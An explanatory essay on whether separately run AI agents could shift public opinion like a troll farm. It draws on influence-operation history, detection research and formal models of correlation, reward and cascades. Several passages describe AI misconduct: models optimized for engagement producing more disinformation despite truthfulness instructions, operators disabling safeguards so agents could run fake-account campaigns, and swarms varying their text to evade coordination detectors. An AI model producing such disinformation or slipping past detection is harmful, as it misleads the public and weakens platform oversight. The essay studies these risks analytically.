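# Influence Operations Without an Organizer: Can Many Uncoordinated AI Agents Do the Work of a Troll Farm?

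## What counts as an influence operation without an organizer

An influence operation is an organized effort to change what a public believes or does, usually while hiding who is behind it. A well-known example is the troll farm, an office whose staff post on social media under invented identities so that paid opinion looks like the opinion of many unconnected people. Troll farms are a form of an older practice, astroturfing, which makes sponsored or staged support look like it came spontaneously from ordinary people. The word plays on AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. In 1985, US Senator Lloyd Bentsen of Texas remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, after he received a flood of postcards and letters that insurance companies had helped to generate.

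Someone has to plan a troll farm's campaign and hide the plan. But many people and companies now run AI programs that can post, comment and reply without human approval. If many of these programs happened to lean the same way, readers might see much the same one-sided crowd that a troll farm would have staged, with no plan to uncover. Whether that can happen depends partly on what counts as organization.

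The Internet Research Agency in St. Petersburg was highly organized. In the 2018 indictment *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, U.S. Department of Justice prosecutors alleged that the agency employed hundreds of people and had separate departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, IT and finance. Its writers, known as specialists, worked day and night shifts to suit US time zones and received lists of US holidays so that their accounts would post suitable content on those days. Managers assigned some accounts to post and others to promote those accounts through links and reposts. They also checked the results. In September 2016 an internal reviewer complained that the specialist running Secured Borders, a Facebook group about immigration, had written too few posts against Hillary Clinton, and called it "imperative to intensify" the criticism.

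An organizer is someone who intends the joint effect of many accounts and directs them toward it. U.S. prosecutors alleged in an indictment that the Internet Research Agency had one, and Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group, confirmed it in 2023 when he told journalists, "I invented it, I created it, I ran it for a long time" (The Moscow Times, *Wagner Founder Prigozhin Admits He Was Behind Russia's Infamous Troll Farms*, 2023).

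An influence operation with an organizer can still push in more than one direction. According to the indictment, two groups under the agency's control held opposing rallies in New York on 12 November 2016, one to support President-elect Trump and the other titled "Trump is NOT my President". Whether a common direction can arise without an organizer is an open question.

The agents in question are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting, with little human direction. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines an agent as an AI that makes plans, handles tasks of several steps and acts on its surroundings with "little to no human oversight". In practice, few agents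 run without any human involvement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed agents, includes systems that do most tasks alone but still need a person's input for critical decisions. The person or company that sets up and runs an agent is its operator. There are already many operators. Casper and colleagues describe OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and its derivatives as the fastest-growing open-source projects in history.

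### Coordination and its degrees

In *What is Coordination Theory?*, the MIT management scholar Thomas Malone (1988) defined coordination as "the additional information processing performed when multiple, connected actors pursue goals", meaning the work that a single actor with the same goals would not have to do. In a car company, people who cut and weld metal are doing production, while people who assign those jobs are coordinating. At the troll farm, writing a post against Clinton is production. Drawing up the shifts, dividing the accounts into main and auxiliary ones and reviewing Secured Borders are coordination, because one person with one account would not need to do them.

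Malone also cautioned that actors, tasks and goals are categories an observer applies, and that the actors themselves may want different things or have no stated aim. In his example, an economist can judge how well a market allocates resources to satisfy consumers, although no buyer or seller is trying to bring that about. A pattern that looks purposeful is therefore weak evidence that anyone had that purpose.

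*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 papers, adapted these ideas to social media. It divides coordinated behavior into actors, actions and intent. Outsiders can see the actions but usually not the intent, which participants conceal or never state, so analysts infer it from what the accounts do. Intent can also be implicit, as when fans of a sports team all act in its support without having agreed on any objective.

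The same survey describes coordinated behavior as varying in its degree of planning, or "orchestration." At the centralized end, a "botmaster" commands a network of automated accounts that carry out the same actions almost at once. In decentralized orchestration, participants organize themselves without a commander. In January 2021, for example, small investors on Reddit talked one another into buying shares of GameStop, and several hedge funds that were betting against the stock took heavy losses. Behavior at the far end is not orchestrated by anyone, such as a viral trend that grows because people imitate what they see others doing.

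Mannocci and colleagues count the viral trend as coordinated behavior. Under Malone's definition it probably is not, because the participants do no extra work toward a joint goal. The disagreement is mostly about the word "coordinated", but it means that a news story about "coordinated accounts" may, in the wider usage, describe accounts that nobody is coordinating.

### Three questions and five cases

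Organizationless influence is a shift in one direction in what people see or believe, produced by many agents with no organizer, no assigned common goal and no agreement. Three questions help to tell whether a given case qualifies:

1. Does anyone intend the joint effect?
2. Did anyone give the agents a common goal?
3. Do the agents know of one another, or communicate?

A yes to either of the first two questions rules a case out. A goal is common only if someone gives it to all the agents, so similar goals set independently by separate operators do not count. Agents can see one another's posts without agreeing on anything, so contact rules a case out only if they use it to settle on a joint aim, as the GameStop investors did.

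| Case | Joint effect intended? | Common goal given? | Knowledge or contact? | Organizationless? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state runs a swarm of agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents receive one goal but do not know of each other | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thousands of assistants share a model's political lean | Not if the lean is an accident | No | No | Yes, if the lean is an accident |
| Operators separately reward agents for attention | No | No | Possibly, as rivals | Yes |
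| Agents copy what is already popular | Not unless someone planted it | No | They see each other's output | Yes, unless someone planted it |

Most writing on AI propaganda concerns state-run swarms. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep persistent identities, coordinate toward shared objectives, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. They expect that a single adversary could operate thousands of personas. They add that agents blur the line between command and emergent behavior when they adapt locally and only occasionally check in with a central node. This makes the organizer harder to find, but the swarm still has one. Even if it drifted and began to push something its operator never wanted, it would not count as an operation without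 an organizer, because the operator set the agents to work as a team.

An influence operation can have an organizer even when its agents don't know who their teammates are. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network of fifty agents. Ten had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a campaign hashtag. The other forty represented organic accounts, which take part in a discussion without belonging to a campaign. In the Common Goal condition, the ten did not know who their teammates were, no human chose their actions, and they had no guidelines for working together. But somebody wrote their instructions and gave all ten the aim of spreading the hashtag.

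An influence operation has an organizer if someone intends the combined effect of its actions. This is separate from autonomy, which depends on who chooses each action. A specialist at the Internet Research Agency who received a list of themes and chose the words had some autonomy, but certainly had an organizer. If a thousand shopkeepers who had never heard of each other each dictated their agent's posts against a new parking charge, word for word, the agents would have no organizer and almost no autonomy. Whether a human is in the loop is therefore poor evidence of whether an operation has an organizer.

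Suppose thousands of assistants run on the same model, each working for a different person. One drafts a comment on a rent law, another summarizes the news about it, and a third answers a tenant's question. If the model leans slightly to one side, their texts will tend to lean too, perhaps without any user noticing. The model is then a shared cause, which makes separate agents act alike without contact. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) quotes a warning about the same mechanism in finance from Gary Gensler, as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, that market participants could herd because they rely on the same signal from one base model or data provider. There is some reason to think a political version would matter, since *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites experiments in which politically biased AI shifted people's opinions when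 it was part of their news reading.

Whether these assistants count as an influence operation without an organizer depends on where their lean came from. If it came from the training data and nobody chose it, there is no organizer. A developer who instilled it to move public opinion would be an organizer in the full sense, and would need few resources because users would distribute the texts. The texts might look identical in both cases.

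Agents that compete for attention have a different shared cause, the reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized language models to win over simulated audiences. On simulated social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. This happened even when the researchers had explicitly told the models to stay truthful. On a real platform with many operators, each wants an audience for itself, largely taken from the others, so their goals are similar but not shared. The platform is harder to classify, because it supplies the reward by ranking posts by engagement. Its managers may well foresee how the reward affects content, but under the test they are organizers only if they aim at that effect. A manager who learned that the ranking favored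 one political side, and kept it for that reason, would have become an organizer.

For copying there is a record from outside the laboratory. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that a few small German wikis accepted their edits, and they began leaving one another the questions and answers of a timed test. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, examined how 1,201 usernames and the wording of the messages came about. The agents were free to call themselves anything, yet only 6% of the pieces in their names were new. The rest, such as "Agent", "Helper" and "Scout", had appeared in earlier names. For two competing ways of writing the same thing, A and B, the researchers modeled the chance that an agent writes A as

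$$P(A \mid \rho) = \mu_A + (1 - \mu_A - \mu_B)\,\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of A among the examples in view, $\mu_A$ is the chance of writing A after seeing only B, and $\mu_B$ is the reverse. With both $\mu$ terms at zero, an agent simply copies in proportion to what it sees. The two terms together averaged 0.09 for terms that agents had coined on the wiki and 0.28 for typographic habits such as capitalization. In other words, the model's own habits put up some resistance to copying, while new coinages went wherever the early writers had taken them.

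The wiki only partly fits the copying case. Nobody had asked the agents to cooperate, but they wrote down answers to help one another, so their contact had a purpose. The spread of "Scout" is a better example, because nothing suggests that any agent was trying to make the name popular. De Marzo and colleagues conclude from the same rule that whoever writes first, or writes while the others are quiet, can steer everyone who comes later. An organizer who understood this would need only a few early posts. The answer to the first of the three questions would then be yes, but almost all of the later copying would look the same as it does when nobody plans anything.

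### Whether "operation" is the wrong word

An obvious objection is that "influence operation without an organizer" contradicts itself, because an operation is something that somebody carries out for a reason. The companies that police influence operations use the word this way. The definition in Facebook's *Threat Report* (2021) requires a strategic goal, and so does the current definition of coordinated inauthentic behavior from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Meta uses that term for accounts that work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. On this view, if nobody has a goal, there is no operation, only something more like a fashion.

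The word "operation" implies an organizer, so "organizationless influence" is the better name for the phenomenon. The question is still whether uncoordinated agents can produce effects that people used to think required an operation. A troll farm works, when it works, by making readers believe that many people have independently reached the same view. Schroeder and colleagues note that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of pooled judgments to beat those of experts, depends on the judgments being independent, and that people may give an artificial consensus more weight than it deserves. A reader who takes a thousand posts from one model for a thousand separate opinions makes the same mistake whether or not anyone intended it. Unlike astroturfing, which hides a sponsor, this kind of influence has no sponsor to hide. That matters for blame and probably for law, but much less for what the reader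 ends up believing.

The objection is right that there is a risk of counting too much as an influence operation. People talk about the same storm on the same day, for example, and explaining that requires no new concept. A claim that separately run agents have done the work of a troll farm needs evidence that their output was similar, that it pushed in a common direction, and that it affected people.

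Similar output means that the agents act alike more often than they would if each acted independently. The wiki record easily meets this definition, but it shows only similar output, because a username containing "Scout" doesn't take a side on any public question and the readers were other agents.

Posts can also favor the same candidate without sharing a phrase. El and Zou's results are ambiguous about whether the posts push opinion in one direction. More disinformation on all sides could leave the balance of opinion unchanged, whereas a general rise in populist rhetoric is closer to a push one way. Their experiment also used simulated audiences, so it cannot establish whether real people would change their opinions.

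An effect on people can be a change in what they see or in what they believe. The first is easier to show, though it still requires a comparison with what their feeds would have contained without the agents. The second is hard to show even for funded, organized campaigns. Schroeder and colleagues report that one percent of users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's Twitter content in 2016, with no detectable effects on opinions or turnout. *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary from Inside Privacy, reports that AI-generated content in general measurably changes beliefs in experiments, but that there is still little evidence of manipulation at scale. However, a search for manipulation could easily miss a change in beliefs that nobody intended.

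## How much organization past influence campaigns needed

Most of what researchers know about influence operations comes from campaigns that had an organizer, because those campaigns leave behind payroll records and court files and are the ones platforms look for and announce. The record therefore shows how organized campaigns work but offers little evidence about whether they needed to be organized.

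### What central instruction leaves behind

The Internet Research Agency divided its labor by persona as well as by shift. *Troll Factories* (Linvill and Warren, 2020) sorts the agency's English-language Twitter accounts into five types. Right Trolls and Left Trolls posed as Americans of the two political camps. News Feeds imitated local news outlets, Hashtag Gamers joined in word games, and Fearmongers spread news of invented crises, such as contaminated turkeys at Thanksgiving. Accounts of the same type behaved consistently from day to day, while different types reacted differently to the same outside event. Linvill and Warren compared the agency to a factory that makes interchangeable parts, each with its own function.

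Outsiders rarely have a full list of a campaign's accounts, which makes it hard to say how those accounts differ from others. An exception is the South Korean secret service's attempt to influence the 2012 national elections, because investigators took the account names from officers' laptops. Using the list in the court documents, Keller, Schoch, Stier and Yang (2020), in *Political Astroturfing on Twitter*, found that the accounts could be identified mainly by what they did together. Features of single accounts, such as signs of automation, were less useful.

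Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, then applied the method to every campaign that Twitter had disclosed up to February 2021. Including the South Korean case, there were 46 campaigns, and the team concentrated on the 33 with at least 50,000 tweets. They linked two accounts if both posted the same message within one minute, or if both retweeted the same message within one minute on at least ten occasions. On average, 74% of a campaign's accounts had such a link to another account in the campaign. The figure was above 80% for the Internet Research Agency's US accounts and about 1% for the ordinary users in the comparison group.

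The comparison group matters because Twitter users picked at random from the whole world would differ from a campaign in language, time zone and interests, so almost any method could tell the two apart. Schoch and colleagues instead drew random users from the target country who posted about as often as the campaign's accounts. For a second, harder sample, they took only users who had also used the campaign's hashtags in the same period. They also studied a genuine grassroots campaign in which German influencers and ordinary users urged people to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Its participants coordinated openly to some extent, yet they posted in unison about as rarely as the random users.

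Schoch and colleagues explain why campaigns that want to look spontaneous still post in unison by the different interests of employer and employee. The organizer wants thousands of convincing citizens, but the hired writer wants to finish the day's work, and can do so faster by pasting one text into several accounts. Checking every persona closely would cost the organizer too much. Campaign accounts also posted mostly during office hours, and less at weekends, or on Fridays for campaigns associated with Muslim-majority countries such as Iran. Even the Internet Research Agency's left-wing and right-wing personas belonged to one connected network. For example, accounts posing as Black Lives Matter activists and accounts posing as Black supporters of gun rights both used the hashtag #OscarsSoWhite.

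If this explanation is right, the traces come from hired labor more than from political purpose. Volunteers who believe in a cause mostly do not leave them. There is also no particular reason to expect them from a program that can write a new post as easily as it can paste an old one.

The 74% does not show that campaigns need central instruction. Twitter chose the cases, and it may have found some of them by looking for accounts that acted together, in which case the method would partly be rediscovering Twitter's own criterion. Schoch and colleagues raise this problem and answer it in part with the South Korean list, which was compiled independently of Twitter. They also note that Twitter released its Iranian accounts in batches several months apart, although accounts in different batches had posted the same messages, so Twitter was probably not using a similar method at the time. This is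 a fair defense of the detection rate, but every case in the sample is still a campaign that somebody ran, because that is what Twitter was disclosing, so the data could not include a one-sided flood of posts with no organizer.

### Organizers with sincere helpers

Kate Starbird of the University of Washington has studied campaigns in which many participants meant what they said. *Disinformation as Collaborative Work* (Starbird, Arif and Wilson, 2019) compares three cases, each with less central direction than the one before. In the first, Internet Research Agency accounts joined both sides of the American argument over Black Lives Matter. In the second, government-backed media, small websites and activists attacked the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organization in Syria. Some of the activists were sincere, and state outlets gave them an audience without having to write their material.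 In the third, online crowds built conspiracy theories about mass shootings and other disasters, with little sign of anyone in charge.

*Influence and Improvisation* (Starbird, DiResta and DeButts, 2023) describes false claims of voter fraud in the 2020 US presidential election as a joint product of politicians, influencers and ordinary people. Donald Trump and his allies had told supporters for months to expect a rigged election, and some supporters then read everyday experiences as proof, without anyone having to plan or assign the specific stories. In Arizona, voters noticed that the felt-tip pens at their polling places bled through the paper, and concluded that officials meant to void their ballots. Election officials said that the machines would count the ballots. Influencers spread the voters' posts anyway, and people took the outcry as further evidence that the election was rigged.

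This still involved some organizing, since leaders who tell supporters to look out for fraud give them a common goal, whether or not they direct anyone. But it shows that a campaign can work with very little direction. The voters were unpaid, posted as themselves and told their stories in their own words, so they avoided the troll farm's problem of bored employees. The politicians told them beforehand to expect fraud and drew attention to their stories afterwards. The conspiracy theories about shootings come closer to having no organizer, although Starbird and colleagues stress how hard it is to tell from outside whether a crowd is acting on its own or being steered.

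### Political slant as a by-product of profit

A cleaner test would be a group of people who had no political aim and worked separately, yet still favored the same side. The usual candidate is Veles, a town in what is now North Macedonia. *How Teens in the Balkans Are Duping Trump Supporters With Fake News*, a November 2016 BuzzFeed News article by Craig Silverman and Lawrence Alexander, reported that people there were running at least 140 websites about US politics. The owners, many of them teenagers or young men, earned money from advertising and said they did not care about Trump. Some had tried left-leaning material, including posts in favor of Bernie Sanders. They settled on pro-Trump stories because nothing else spread as well on Facebook.

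Taken at face value, this is the best human precedent for influence without an organizer. Each owner could try both sides, see which one made money, and drop the other. If a hundred owners do this on the same platform with the same audience, they will tend to get the same answer, because the result depends on what American readers choose to share. Their sites will then lean the same way, although none of the owners set out to help a candidate.

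Two facts complicate the Veles case. The owners copied much of their material from partisan American websites, whose writers presumably did intend the slant, so Veles spread a message that others had written. And in 2018 a joint investigation by BuzzFeed News, the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project and other partners reported that a Macedonian media lawyer had helped launch the industry, which had not simply sprung up among apolitical teenagers, and had worked with two American partners in the months around the election. This does not show that the lawyer organized everyone else's websites, but it suggests that many owners may have imitated an early success. Imitation would explain the websites' shared slant about as well as a hundred separate experiments would. Most of the owners probably did not care about the slant they produced, but it is harder to maintain that nobody in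 the chain intended it.

The second case is more recent and weaker. In November 2025, X, formerly Twitter, began to show which country an account operates from, and users found that some prominent accounts posing as American Trump supporters were based abroad. The Guardian reported that MAGANationX, with nearly 400,000 followers, was in eastern Europe, and that an Ivanka Trump fan account with about a million followers was in Nigeria. Money is a plausible motive, because X pays popular accounts based on the engagement they attract, and a modest payment in dollars buys more in a poorer country.

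However, an account's location doesn't show why it posts or whether it acts alone. A foreign government, a marketing firm and a student working alone would all appear under the same country label. The labels can also be wrong if the user is traveling or using a VPN, a service that disguises where a user is connecting from. And people looked mainly for embarrassing examples among their political opponents, so the accounts that made the news don't show how foreign-run accounts lean overall. Those accounts fit the Veles pattern, but showing that separate profit seekers produced a slant by accident would require knowing who ran them, whether the owners had tried other politics first, and what the other foreign-run accounts were posting.

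### What organization supplied, and what agents supply without it

Troll farm organizers paid for staff and supervision to get about six things that scattered individuals would not have provided.

| What organization supplied | How a troll farm got it | Can separately run agents supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Hundreds of paid writers | Yes, if enough people run agents |
| Persistence | Salaries and shifts | Yes, as long as the content pays or costs little |
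| False identities | Staff invented and maintained personas | Mostly, and they may not need them |
| Adaptation | Managers reviewed results and gave new instructions | Each agent can adapt, but nobody can redeploy the others |
| Timing | Schedules and daily instructions | Only if something outside sets the moment |
| Consistent message | Lists of themes, and reviews of posts | Only if the agents have a shared cause |

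The evidence is strongest for volume of output. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia that had adopted generative AI. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site published more articles after the change, and that a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. Schroeder and colleagues also cite experiments in which small models on ordinary computers wrote short political messages in the voices of invented people, in less time and for less money. They caution that a campaign costs more than its text, and that nobody has tested these small models in a real coordinated campaign.

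Keeping up an influence campaign used to be expensive because winning trust takes time. David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, told reporters that operations like one Iranian network often build relationships before introducing political messages. The Record reported that the network had about 300 accounts and pages, and that its Instagram personas had some 41,000 followers but got very little engagement from real users. An AI agent can keep up small talk for months at almost no cost, whoever runs it.

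Persistence can also mean staying with a message that is not working, and an organizer still matters for that. The Veles site owners who tried pro-Sanders content dropped it because it did not make money. A manager at the Internet Research Agency could order more posts against Clinton whether or not readers liked them. Agents whose operators each want attention will presumably behave like the Veles owners. They may push an audience further in a direction it already leans, but they are unlikely to keep promoting an unpopular cause.

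False identities are a partial exception, because unorganized agents have less use for them. A troll farm needs to exaggerate its numbers, but ten thousand agents with ten thousand different operators do not. They can post under their operators' real names and still mislead a reader who assumes that each operator came up with the argument independently. A model can invent a persona for an operator who wants one, but Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues list things that people still contribute, including access to accounts, knowledge of the local culture and the credibility of an established identity. They add that models remain weaker in many African languages, and that factual and cultural errors can expose a synthetic persona.

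An agent can adapt on its own by trying a post, watching the response and changing the next one. Separately run agents probably have somewhat less reach than a troll farm because they lack its division of labor. That lack matters less for the direction of their output, since the Veles site operators had no such division either and their output still leaned one way.

Timing and a consistent message are harder, because both require agents to have something in common. A breaking news story can set the timing, as it does for people. In Veles, the common message came from the audience's tastes and the partisan websites that everyone was copying. Separately run agents could get a common message the same way, or from the model they share, but being cheap to run isn't enough to give them one. Ten thousand agents with unrelated leanings would add a lot of text to a debate without shifting it in any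 particular direction.

### Organized campaigns that run on agents

Organizers can use the same cheap agents, so the natural comparison for uncoordinated agents is an organized campaign that also uses them. In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI swarms could overcome the limits of human-run operations. They cite the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign as an example of one limited by cost, the pace of human work and slow revision. They do not attribute its meager results to technical shortcomings alone, because the campaign also aimed to spread uncertainty and distrust.

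They name five advances. Agents can coordinate in real time without waiting for central commands. They can map a social network, find receptive communities and tailor messages to them. They can write and post in varied, human-like ways, which defeats detectors that look for copied text and synchronized posting. They can test many versions of a message and spread the most effective ones. And they can run around the clock for as long as the operator likes. Only the first advance requires agents to work together. A single agent with one operator could do the other four to some degree, so the argument about swarms is also relevant to agents outside a swarm.

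Schroeder and colleagues think that the harms depend largely on whether platforms keep rewarding engagement over authenticity, and that people may respond by moving to smaller communities or relying more on verified news outlets.

Reports of real campaigns have since appeared. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) described leaked documents suggesting that GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a republished New York Times investigation from September 2026, cited unnamed US officials and security researchers who said that groups in Iran, China and Israel had released hundreds of agents built on freely available Chinese models. The agents opened networks of fake accounts on the major platforms and filled them with posts about politics and current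 events. Officials called it one of the first times that agents based on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including the coordination of messages. Investigators concluded that states backed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns, and traced two Israeli ones to private companies.

People organized all of these campaigns and decided their purpose. In most cases, the operators had switched off the safeguards that normally stop a model from creating fake accounts. The same sources described the campaigns as crude.

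The Iranian case allows a partial check. The Times reported that accounts posing as everyday Americans spread views hostile to the Republican Party and had nearly 80,000 followers. Meta disclosed what looks like the same network in its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, a summary by the advocacy group Combat Antisemitism Movement, says about 79,400 accounts followed the network. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed only four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts, and that the operators had used AI to create some of the content. A handful of people could run 35 accounts by hand. Meta's description and the officials' may both be accurate, since Meta sees only its own platforms and the officials may know more about how the operators worked. Still,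 using AI for some of the content is much less than using it at every stage of a campaign, and we can't tell from the follower count which description is closer to the truth.

US officials linked one of the two campaigns to IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company, and said that the campaign's accounts had commented on the coming Israeli elections, some for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and some against. IntelEye denies running influence campaigns and says it was doing defensive research into how people could misuse poorly safeguarded models. According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), co-founder Maor Sellek said that the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents, that only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement. If those figures are right, working accounts were harder to get than text. Because the accounts posted on both sides,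 it is also unclear whether even a single operator's agents pushed opinion in one direction.

A month after the Times investigation, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues wrote that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. The two accounts are compatible because they concern different degrees of autonomy. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues divide AI-enabled campaigns into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write or translate messages. At the second, many accounts keep distinct synthetic identities, but people largely direct them. At the third, agents respond to engagement and coordinate with less supervision. At the fourth, the agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. As the officials described them, the 2026 campaigns reached the second level and perhaps parts of the third. Nothing in the reporting suggests that they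 reached the fourth, and "crude" campaigns with hundreds of agents are not proof of mature swarms at scale.

Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect campaigns that mix people and AI to come first. In one version, a central team generates material, and real people with established reputations choose, edit and post it so that a planned campaign looks grassroots. This resembles what Starbird and colleagues found in 2020, except that the participants no longer have to think of the stories.

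Even the lowest rung of the ladder applies only to an influence campaign that somebody is running. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues state that a large volume of AI-generated political content is not necessarily a swarm, because a swarm's agents must pursue an influence objective together. Their finding is therefore about organized campaigns and does not show whether agents with separate operators are already skewing what people see.

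## How agents that never communicate can push the same way

Posts from separately run agents will favor one side overall only if something pushes many of the agents the same way. This could be a cause they share, such as the model they run on, or a reward that makes one kind of post multiply and another disappear. The agents could also copy what earlier agents left in public view. Campbell and Knight, who work on AI testing at the data company Scale AI, argue that interactions among many agents can produce harm even when no single agent does anything wrong. Their argument fits copying well, but agents that share a cause can favor the same side without interacting.

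### A shared cause

Suppose 10,000 people in a city each have an agent that posts about a proposed parking charge, and each agent is equally likely to write for or against it. If the agents choose independently, the share of posts in favor will nearly always fall between 49% and 51%.

Now let all the agents read the same local news site. Some mornings its top story makes every agent a little more likely to write in favor, and other mornings a little less likely. The agents' choices are now correlated, which means that one agent's post gives a slight hint about what another agent wrote. To see how much this matters, write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of a single agent's stance and $r$ for the average correlation between two agents. The variance of the average stance of $n$ agents is then

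$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl(1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr)$$

A group of $m$ independent agents would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents whose average would vary just as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where neighbors tend to give similar answers and so count for less than the same number of strangers. With 10,000 agents and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number of independent voices is about 20, and the share of posts in favor can easily land between 28% and 72%. A news story that typically moves each agent's chance of writing in favor by 11 percentage points is enough to produce this small correlation. As $n$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$, so a million agents would still amount to about 20 voices.

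Correlation alone makes lopsided days common, but it doesn't determine which side they favor. Over a year of unrelated news stories, the city would see about as many days dominated by supporters of the charge as by opponents. For posts to favor one side over the long run, the agents must share a bias, meaning that their average is away from 50%. If every agent has a 60% chance of writing in favor, about 60% of the posts will be in favor, even if the agents are otherwise independent. Adding a correlation of 0.05 leaves the long-run average at 60% but makes the share on single days swing between roughly 39% and 81%.

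Whether a shared cause acts as correlation or as bias depends largely on how often it changes. A news feed changes daily, so its pushes tend to average out over months. A model's lean stays the same until operators switch to another model. The lean may have arisen by chance in training, but once thousands of agents use the model, it recurs in every post they write. A shared schedule has less effect than either because it makes posts arrive together without favoring a side.

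A shared cause pushes agents in a common direction only if it reaches a large share of them, affects their stance on a contested question, and still has that effect after operators add their own instructions. It would not do so if enough agents ran on each of several models with opposite leans, or if operators told their agents what to argue.

### A shared reward

A reward can push agents in the same direction even if they start with no lean. This may have happened with the Veles website owners, who dropped what did not make money. Suppose that the two sides begin with equal numbers of posts, that each post against the parking charge gets 5% more attention than a post for it, and that everyone scales output in proportion to attention. The ratio of the two sides is then multiplied by 1.05 each round. After 50 rounds it is about 11.5 to 1, and 92% of posts oppose the charge. This can happen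 without any agent seeing another agent's posts. The next section describes experiments that reward language models for attention.

The example assumes that the 5% advantage never changes, which is unlikely. Readers who have seen forty posts against the charge may skip the forty-first, while the few posts in favor face little competition for their audience. If the advantage disappears once 70% of posts are on one side, the split will settle there. Audiences can also differ. If half the city likes posts against the charge and the other half likes posts in favor, agents will divide into two camps, and each reader may see a more one-sided feed even though the overall split has not changed. Agents will therefore push the same way only if most of them face an audience or ranking system with the same preference, and that preference lasts as the favored side becomes crowded. Their operators must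 also not much mind which side they end up on.

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) works out a similar trade-off for writing style. In its model, authors can move their writing toward the norm of a language model. They gain a reward $b$ for conforming, pay a cost $c$ for being inauthentic, and place a value $\theta$ on being distinctive. If all authors are alike and $b$ is no larger than $\theta$, nobody conforms. If $b$ lies between $\theta$ and $2\theta$, each author conforms to the degree

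$$\lambda = \frac{b - \theta}{b + c - \theta}$$

although the authors as a group would do best not to conform at all. With $b = 1.5$, $\theta = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, for example, $\lambda$ is one half. The model is about style, and its norm is a language model's way of writing. For political posts the norm would be whatever the audience rewards. The same condition probably applies, though: a shared reward narrows what people write only if fitting in pays better than standing out.

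### Copying what others leave behind

Biologists use the word stigmergy for coordination through traces in the environment. A termite adds mud where it finds mud, and a mound rises without any termite signaling to another. Posts, trending lists and the number of likes are traces of the same kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as a "global, persistent, agent-first scratchpad" that connected 150,000 agents. Because the traces persist, an agent that starts today can copy from one that stopped last week.

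*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) gives the standard model of copying. People decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person has a private signal, a hint that is right with probability $p$, and can see what everyone before them chose but not those people's signals. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the person tosses a coin.

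Let $p$ be 70%, and suppose that the thing is in fact good. The first person simply follows the signal. The second person can work out the first person's signal from the choice. If the second signal agrees, the second person makes the same choice, and if it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and the coin decides. This gives three outcomes:

| First two people | How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
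| Both adopt | Two good signals, or a good one, then a bad one and a coin toss for adopting | 0.49 + 0.105 = 0.595 |
| Both reject | Two bad signals, or a bad one, then a good one and a coin toss for rejecting | 0.09 + 0.105 = 0.195 |
| They split | Conflicting signals, and the coin follows the second signal | 0.21 |

After two adoptions, the third person should adopt even with a bad signal, because the thing is still about 57% likely to be good. Since the third person would adopt with either signal, the fourth learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after that. This is an informational cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information. After two rejections, everyone rejects for the same reason. If the first two people split, their choices cancel out and the third person decides as if they were the first.

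The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.595 + 0.195), or about 25%. For any $p$ it is

$$\frac{(1-p)(2-p)}{2\,(1-p+p^2)}$$

Cascades also start early. With 70% signals, the chance that none has begun after ten people is about 0.04%.

A thousand people who pooled their signals would almost never get the answer wrong, but if they all relied on one shared signal, they would all get it wrong 30% of the time. People who watch each other's choices do hardly better than that, even though each has separate information.

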